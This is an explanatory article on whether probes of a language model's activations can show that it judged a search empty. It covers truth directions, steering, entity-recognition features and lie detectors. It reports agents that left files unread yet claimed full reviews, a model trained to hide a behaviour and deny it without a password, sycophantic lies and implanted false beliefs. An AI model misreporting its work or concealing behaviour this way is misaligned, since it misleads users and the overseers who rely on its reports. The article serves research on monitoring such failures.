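# Can a language model's internal representations reveal its judgment that a search found nothing?

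## What an empty search is, and how researchers look inside a model for it

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. People now use such programs to look for things: security flaws in code, errors in proofs, gaps in a safety plan. Quite often the answer is that there is nothing to find. Take a simple case. A developer gives a model a 300-line file and asks for a security review, and the model replies "no vulnerabilities found". Three different states could lie behind that reply:

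- The model did not search. It had the file in front of it and wrote the usual ending of a review without checking the code for flaws.
- The model searched and found nothing.
- The model found something, and the reply leaves it out.

An *empty-search judgment* is a model's conclusion that something is absent, based on having looked for it and not found it. The developer sees the same three words whether or not the model has made such a judgment. The question is whether the judgment leaves a trace in the numbers the model computes as it works, and whether a researcher can read that trace.

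The difference matters to anyone who relies on the review. Suppose one file in five has a serious flaw, and a proper search by this model catches 90% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the model searched and found nothing, the chance that the file is flawed drops from 20% to about 2.4% (0.02 divided by 0.82). If the model did not search, the chance is still 20%. If it found something, the file is certainly flawed and the report is false.

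In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks to do as agents, with tools for opening and searching files. They then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its report. In one security audit, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files, told the user it had read the full source, and flagged none of the four flaws the researchers had planted.

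A log of opened files catches that kind of failure. It doesn't help with the 300-line file, because the whole file is already in the model's input and the log looks the same whether or not the model examined it. Even in the agent runs, when every line needed to spot a planted flaw had entered the input, the final report mentioned the flaw only 83.2% of the time. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without marking the change. The researchers are inclined to think the model never registered the fault and wrote out the familiar argument instead, but they present this as an interpretation, and the text of the approval can't confirm it or rule it out.

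*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent claiming to have verified something state what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is. This would help somewhat, but the same model writes that statement too. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues that a model with a secret goal, which it always denies, may leave no evidence in its outputs. As an example, the team built a model that works the word "incidentally" into every answer about physics and denies doing so unless the user supplies a password.

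### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The code in Smyth and colleagues' security audit had 2,253 lines and about 17,400 tokens. At that rate, a 300-line file would have roughly 2,300 tokens.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is an *activation*. The activations at one position across the layers form the *residual stream*, a running record of what the model has computed there.

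Layers add to this record. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes the stream as a sum:

activation at a layer = the token's starting vector + everything that the model's components have written there so far

If a component in the middle of the model computed that the file holds no flaw, it would have to write that result into the residual stream before later layers could use it, so a researcher can look for the judgment there. Attention also moves results to later tokens, so a conclusion about line 40 may appear at the last token of the file or at the token just before the reply begins.

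### Reading activations with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016:

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The term *w*·*h* is the sum of each number in *h* multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total, *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, into a probability between 0 and 1. For a toy activation of two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), with *w* = (1.5, 1) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82. One can also picture *w* as a direction in the space of activations, with the probe measuring how far *h* lies along it.

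To train a probe, a researcher needs examples with known labels. For the security review, that means a large set of reviews in which someone has established whether the model searched and what it found. Establishing these labels is the hard part. The researcher runs the model on the reviews, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other. This does not change the model. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used in training.

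*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers took activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their plain linear probe averaged its score over all the tokens of a request. They kept the prompts for training, validation and testing separate, and used the validation set to choose the score at which the probe raises an alarm. Google has since put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini. One advantage of probes is that they need very little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

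A probe can score well on a test even if it has memorised its training examples and learned little about the model, a problem that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses at length. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that score from the real one. Linear probes tend to do well on this check, unlike more complicated ones, which is a reason to keep probes simple. However, a linear probe misses whatever the model stores in a nonlinear form.

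The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for "the model searched" gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three reviews with a search behind them, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two reviews without one. Of the six possible pairs, the searched review scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

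A probe with a high AUROC on familiar cases may do badly on unfamiliar ones. *Transfer* is how well a probe trained on one kind of case works on another without retraining, and it is often poor. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One of their remedies was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so that a short harmful passage does not get lost in a long text. This works when the probe is looking for something that appears at a particular place in the text. Since an absence doesn't, a probe for it probably has to read a position where the model has already combined its findings.

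### Steering, and whether the model uses what a probe reads

A successful probe shows that information is readable from a model's representations, but not that the model uses it. For example, if most of the clean files in the training set are short, a probe for "nothing found" could score well by detecting file length, and its success would not be evidence about the model's verdict. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a model may also use a feature the probe can't find, so a probe's failure does not show that the feature is unused.

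Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations. *Steering* means adding a direction *w* to the activations *h* while the model runs, giving *h* + *αw*, where *α* sets the strength, and checking whether the output changes. If adding a supposed "nothing found" direction made a model call a file clean after it had spotted a flaw, that would be evidence that the direction contributes to the verdict. Researchers can also remove a direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues located a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance dropped. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts the rule that if a probe scores well but interventions change few answers, the probe has probably picked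 up an accidental pattern in the dataset.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into thousands of simpler features, and ranked those features once by how closely they line up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were important only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

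The changes were almost entirely from True to False and did not make the model more accurate. So the features on both lists controlled the answer, but most of the features that aligned with the probe had little effect on it. The gap between what can be read from a model and what controls its output also differs between models. In two Llama models, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions for the category a thing belongs to that were readable and fairly effective in changing the models' word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, the categories were often readable, but the directions had only weak control over the predictions.

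An overseer may not care much whether a probe detects the model's verdict or a by-product of the search, because a probe that reliably separates real reviews from token ones is useful either way. But nothing ties a by-product to the verdict, so it may disappear when the kind of file or the model changes.

### Two hypotheses about absence

People also have to conclude that things are absent, and psychologists have studied how they do it. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, imagines a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. The shopper smells nothing, sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose works, and concludes that the shop has no durians. The mandarin supports the shopper's belief that they would have noticed a durian, although it gives no information about the shop's stock. Without that belief, the lack of a smell would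 not be evidence that durians are absent. Other negative conclusions have direct evidence, as when a phone showing 2:30 indicates that it is not yet three o'clock.

This contrast suggests two rival hypotheses about language models. Under the *own-signal hypothesis*, a model that has searched and found nothing carries a signal in its residual stream that is absent when it never searched or when it found a flaw. Under the *missing-signal hypothesis*, the model has a signal only for "found". An empty search then looks the same inside the model as no search at all, and the model writes "no vulnerabilities found" by default.

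To distinguish the two hypotheses, researchers need to compare a model that searched and found nothing with a model that did not search. If they have removed giveaways such as different instructions, a probe's AUROC should be well above 0.5 under the own-signal hypothesis and about 0.5 under the missing-signal hypothesis. Comparing reviews of clean files with reviews of flawed ones would not distinguish the hypotheses, since the "found" signal is present only in reviews of flawed files and a probe should therefore succeed under either. Like the shopper, a model might also combine the lack of a "found" signal with a separate record of coverage, meaning how much of the material it searched. A probe could then tell an empty search from no search even though the model had no signal for absence itself.

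The own-signal hypothesis has some precedent in brains. Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, cite recordings of single neurons in monkeys that fire just before the animal reports seeing nothing, and of similar neurons in crows. In their own experiment, they recorded the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains and trained decoders, which are much like probes, on two kinds of absence: failing to see a faint pattern, and the number zero. Each decoder worked on its own task, and the decoders for zero also transferred between numerals and sets of dots. Transfer between zero and the unseen pattern failed almost completely, although a decoder for colour transferred across all the tasks. If language models are at all similar, which nobody has shown, they may have several unrelated signals for absence, and a probe for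 one would miss the rest. Mazor draws on human behaviour that fits the missing-signal hypothesis better. People tend to be slower and less confident when they judge that something is absent, as one would expect if they have to infer it.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a language model's internal representations after an empty search with those after no search, so the evidence is indirect. The closest work is *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026), which trained probes on five open-weight models. The probes scored a vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This compares flawed code with clean code, and both hypotheses predict the result.

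## How recalled facts are marked as true or false

When a language model reads "The city of Paris is in France", its activations differ systematically from when it reads "The city of Paris is in Japan". Researchers have studied this difference since at least 2022, and recalled facts are probably the best-understood case of a judgment that a probe can detect. A probe for the judgment that a search found nothing should meet the same standard. It should work on new topics and new wordings, and shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction should change the model's answers.

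### How researchers found a truth direction

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. The researcher writes each claim in an affirmed and a denied version and records the activations for both, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. The method then looks for a probe *p* whose two probabilities behave like those of a claim and its opposite. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the quantity that the probe has to minimise, averaged over all pairs:

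[1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻)]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. However, a claim and its opposite can differ in ways other than truth, and Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that unsupervised probes of this kind fail when truth is not the most prominent difference.

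In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead trained a small neural network on a model's activations for sentences labeled true or false. The network detected truth more reliably than the probability the model assigned to each sentence, which also depended on sentence length and word frequency.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to rule out such accidents in their study of LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements from a few fixed templates, so that little besides truth varied within each set.

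Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. The replacements that mattered were at the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. They took their readings at the full stop, where the model seems to summarize the whole statement.

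Next they computed a direction by subtracting one average from another:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

Here *μ*⁺ is the mean activation for true statements and *μ*⁻ is the mean for false ones. Passing *θ*·*x* through the sigmoid function gives the mass-mean probe.

They then tested whether probes trained on one topic work on another. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of negated statements, which suggests that the truth probes were not just detecting probable text. In negated statements, the probable version tends to be the false one. For example, the 70B model rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in".

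Finally, they added *θ* to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much this closed the gap between the model's answers to true and false statements. In the 13B model, adding the mass-mean direction from affirmative and negated city statements closed 85% of the gap, and subtracting it closed 97%. A direction found by logistic regression on the same statements closed 33% and 52%, although the two probes were about equally accurate. The mass-mean direction for likely text closed 70% and 54% even though it made a poor truth probe, a result that remained unexplained.

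This structure comes from the model's training rather than from the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same kinds of probe on statements about animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that training produces these encodings because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that tracks whether a text is accurate can better predict the rest of it. Their one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. Training may put less pressure on a model to mark empty searches, since a report that someone looked and found nothing rarely comes with evidence of how well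 they looked.

### Negation, and claims that there is no X

In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the early probes, when trained on affirmative statements, misjudged negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Adding negated statements to the training data did not solve the problem.

Marks and Tegmark found part of the reason in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. In somewhat later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. They suggest that the early layers may represent something like close association, such as the one between "Beijing" and "China", which is there whether or not the sentence contains "not".

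Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the pattern with two directions. One, *t*_G, is a general truth direction. The other, *t*_P, depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

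*τ* *t*_G + *τs* *t*_P

Affirmative statements therefore separate along *t*_G + *t*_P, and negated statements along *t*_G − *t*_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements measures along *t*_G + *t*_P. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is 2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²). If *t*_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. If the lengths are equal, its scores don't separate true from false, and if *t*_G is longer, it scores true statements higher. Marks and Tegmark saw these three results in this order from early to late layers.

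*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier that estimates the two directions separately reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. It also detected 95% of the lies LLaMA3-8B told in 52 realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Bürger concedes that *t*_G might be a mixture of other features that have so far been correlated.

Truth probes generalize better to negated statements in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success.

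Polarity matters for an empty search because the conclusion is usually a negative sentence, such as "there is no hard-coded password in this file". The product *τs* is positive exactly when the claim without its "no" is true. For this sentence, a positive value along *t*_P would therefore indicate that the file has a hard-coded password. A probe that relies on *t*_P could be measuring whether the model found something, and might give a correct "no" a low score because of its wording. One way to check is to state the same verdict affirmatively ("the program gets every password from outside this file") and compare the scores.

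A probe that passed this check would still have been tested on an easier kind of claim. The negated statements in these studies are about facts a model can recall, such as where a city is, but a model has to read a file to establish whether it contains a password.

### One truth direction or many

Some studies found truth probes that transferred widely, and others found probes that failed as soon as the task changed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings are right, because a model holds truth directions of varying generality at the same time. They built sets of true and false statements of five types:

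- definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical: "I told the jury the correct information"

The ethical set has 4,000 short items, and the others have about 1,200 each. In the ethical set, "true" means most people would consider the behaviour acceptable.

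Ying and colleagues also built a set of sycophantic lies. They asked a model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. Then they asked again, adding a biography of a user with scientific expertise who favoured a particular option. They counted a case as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In another set, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, so the user expected a false statement and a true one counted as the lie.

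On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of case they were trained on. A probe trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but these truth-type probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lies and on the dishonest-person set. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one. A general direction therefore exists, although the probes trained on narrower sets did not find it, and their low scores do not show that the model represents sycophantic lying in an unrelated way.

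How well a probe transferred depended on the angle between directions, provided the angle was measured in the right way. Ying and colleagues compared two probe directions, *w*_A and *w*_B, with

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A · *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Using Σ gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. This matters because each activation vector has 8,192 numbers, but the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. The adjusted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for an ordinary cosine. A researcher with a probe for empty searches could use the adjusted measure to compare the probe's direction with known truth directions.

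Ying and colleagues then removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on the remainder. Each probe was accurate on its own type of statement and close to chance on the others, which shows that the model also has directions specific to each type. Training a model to be an assistant also changes how the directions are arranged. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, before this training, and 0.62 in the chat version.

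Domain-specific directions worked better for steering than the general one. Ying and colleagues added directions to a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it 1,024 factual questions, comparing the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind. Domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and steering mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction reduced the difference because it mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy. The direction for sycophantic lying reduced the difference even more.

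If empty-search judgments follow this pattern, a truth probe trained on facts could fail on code reviews even though the model's verdict is readable. That failure would be a reason to train a probe on reviews, not to conclude that the verdict is missing. The ethical results are mildly encouraging because probes trained on plain facts could still read "this behaviour is acceptable", which is an assessment rather than a recalled fact. But the items are short and match common opinion, so a model may be able to sort them by little more than familiarity.

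### When the truth depends on the context

The statement "this file has no hard-coded password" is true of some files and false of others, so a model has to check it against the file rather than recall the answer. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on plain facts carry over to judgments that depend on a supplied text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B passages with questions about them, and news articles paired with either an accurate summary or one containing invented details. The probes generally separated right answers from wrong ones and accurate summaries from faulty ones, and they did better when the prompt included worked examples. However, the probes scored answers and summaries that were already written, and the source texts were short.

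A probe's truth score that responds to context may also respond to irrelevant context. Schouten and colleagues placed a premise before a hypothesis and measured how far the premise moved the probe's score. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the score of "The children are wet". They then replaced the premise with an unrelated one, or with random characters, and calculated an error by dividing the resulting shift by the shift from the relevant premise. Suppose the relevant premise raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.6. The error is then 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. A probe that ignored irrelevant text would have an error of 0.

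Schouten and colleagues tested Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Premises generally changed the truth score of a hypothesis, but irrelevant premises often changed it too. When the researchers shifted the activations of the premise along a truth direction, the score of the hypothesis also changed, which suggests that the model uses these directions when it draws inferences. In a code review, a comment such as "input already checked" acts as a premise and could raise the truth score of "this function is safe" even if the code never checks the input.

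Long conversations can even reverse a probe's true and false scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions with Gemma 3 27B. They began with a prompt announcing "opposite day", when the model should answer everything wrongly. After a few turns, the probe scored false answers as true and true answers as false. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, which made the probe robust to such prompts.

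The improved probe still failed in ordinary role-play. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which an AI system comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras. In both, the probe's readings stayed roughly stable for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to produce this effect. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, and readings changed little in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

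Lampinen and colleagues think the flips reflect the role the model is playing at that moment rather than a change in what it knows. Either way, a probe used to monitor a long review could be checked on general facts at the start, appear reliable throughout, and still give reversed readings for claims about the code under discussion.

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing instruction to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved the results considerably. A similar instruction about what the model had searched might help a probe for empty searches, but it might also prompt the model to make a judgment it had not made during the review.

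### Facts from prompts, training and role-play

A model can also assert something because its prompt or its training supplied the claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One method used a system prompt, the most effective of 20 attempts. Another trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treat the false fact as true. The false facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

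A standard truth probe gave similar results for prompted models and models trained on documents. In both cases, it mostly classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd facts. But prompted models often abandoned the false claim when another model argued against it or when the prompt told them to rely on common sense. The document-trained models mostly kept asserting it and used it in later reasoning.

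Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and looked for any direction that separated false from true, testing it each time on a fact not used to find it. The test detected most of the implanted false facts. It missed the most plausible of those implanted by training on documents, including every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean disbelief. One of their probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems.

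So if the user has written that last month's audit found nothing, the model may represent "this file has no flaws" as true because the prompt says so. A standard probe would then give the claim a high truth score and would not reveal that the model never checked the file.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether models believe what they say when they play historical figures. A model playing Darwin, for example, will assert that a luminiferous aether carries light. For each of 15 characters, the researchers wrote false statements that the character would have accepted and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the truth scores so that 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

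Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a character, or training it on 300 answers in the character's voice, changed what it said but had little effect on these scores. The training raised scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the trained models defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and those models defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift was 0.28, on false statements about historical atrocities. It came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

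Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject. The cosine between this endorsement direction and the truth direction was −0.003, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The model therefore represents what its character would say almost independently of what it represents as true. A model acting as a security reviewer may likewise represent "no vulnerabilities found" as what a reviewer would write. A probe trained on finished reviews could pick up that signal instead of the model's own judgment about whether it found any vulnerabilities.

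These small shifts are hard to reconcile with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw, or with the prompted facts that Slocum and colleagues' probe classified as true. The disagreement has no single obvious cause, because the studies used different prompts and read activations at different positions, and Lampinen and colleagues also used a different model.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point to another limitation, which is that Sturgeon and colleagues put the false statements in the user's message. They collected 8,916 answers that three models wrote themselves, half as a normal assistant and half as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer had followed a character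 prompt and every true one a normal prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

Several probes did much worse when von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. One that reads the model's response to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it mostly ranked false answers above true ones. This is partly because many probes track whether an answer follows instructions. A new probe, whose training data included prompts that demand the wrong answer, scored 0.98 under both conditions. A test of a probe for empty searches needs to hold the instructions constant in the same way.

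## When memory returns nothing: known and unknown names

A language model can recall which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it has nothing to recall when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about. This is about the simplest kind of empty search, a single lookup of one name in what the model learned during training. Researchers have also studied the internal workings of this kind most closely.

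### Features for known and unknown names

Much of this work relies on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in the activation *h*. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so researchers can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

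Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for features that track whether a model knows a person or thing. They took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the cases in between. They then read the activations at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

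unknown score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for unknown entities. For known entities, the subtraction is reversed. To find general features, the researchers picked those with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. This gave two separate features. In Gemma 2 2B, one is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the other on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

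Steering the chat version of the model with these features changed how often it refused to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% on 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

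Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, yes or no. Steering with the unknown-entity direction moved its answers about known entities towards "no", and steering with the known-entity direction moved its answers about unknown ones slightly towards "yes". But without steering, the model already leaned towards "yes" for names it did not know, so its answers would have misled a reader even though the activations at the name contained a usable signal. The team found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

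### When "can't answer" is the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays and wants a one-word answer. Their method estimates how much each feature contributes to other features and to the next word. In outline:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
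2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. The question also activates features related to sports, which favour naming a sport.
4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the sports features and the reply begins with an apology.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Declining by default seems to come from training the model to be an assistant. Without the chat format, the same model completed the sentence about Batkin with "pickleball".

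The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

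Suppression of the model's default "can't answer" features explains one kind of hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. They suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had no correct title, and it produced a plausible guess. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not name a paper.

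A model often recognises a name but lacks the particular fact being asked for. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B had partial knowledge of 1,865 of 3,669 entities, getting at least one fact right and at least one wrong about each. Their linear probes predicted, before the model answered, whether it would recall a given fact, with an AUROC of 0.90. However, they labelled a fact as known if the right answer was mostly among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and as forgotten if it was mostly in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. This leaves out borderline cases, which a monitor would also have to handle.

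### Do models use these features?

The steering results suggest that models use the unknown-entity feature to decide whether to answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B and reached a more cautious conclusion. The two features did separate known from unknown entities, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity one. Strong steering also raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model left unanswered, from 33% to 79%.

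But steering of that strength pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set the unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value, the share of unanswered questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. If the feature carried the whole judgment, the model should then have declined both sets equally often. Copying the value reproduced only 12% of the difference in how often the model declined, and that effect was not clearly above zero.

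A broader direction did better in one model. Che and Li subtracted the average activation for known entities from the average for unknown ones, much as researchers do to find a truth direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying values along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference, but replacing them with values from known entities removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Other parts of Llama may carry the same information and make up for the loss. Either way, a single autoencoder feature seems to capture a small part of a judgment that is spread more widely through the model.

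A direction that detects unknown names also may not control refusal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that separated real from fake entities in Gemma 2 2B with an AUROC of 1.0. They built a detection direction in two ways, and both versions were nearly perpendicular to the direction that produces refusals, at about 83° and 93°. Steering along the version derived from activations made the model fabricate more. The probe's perfect score may partly reflect spelling, because many of the fake names, such as the country "Norlandia", look invented. But one part of the model also separated common real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly, which spelling is less likely to explain.

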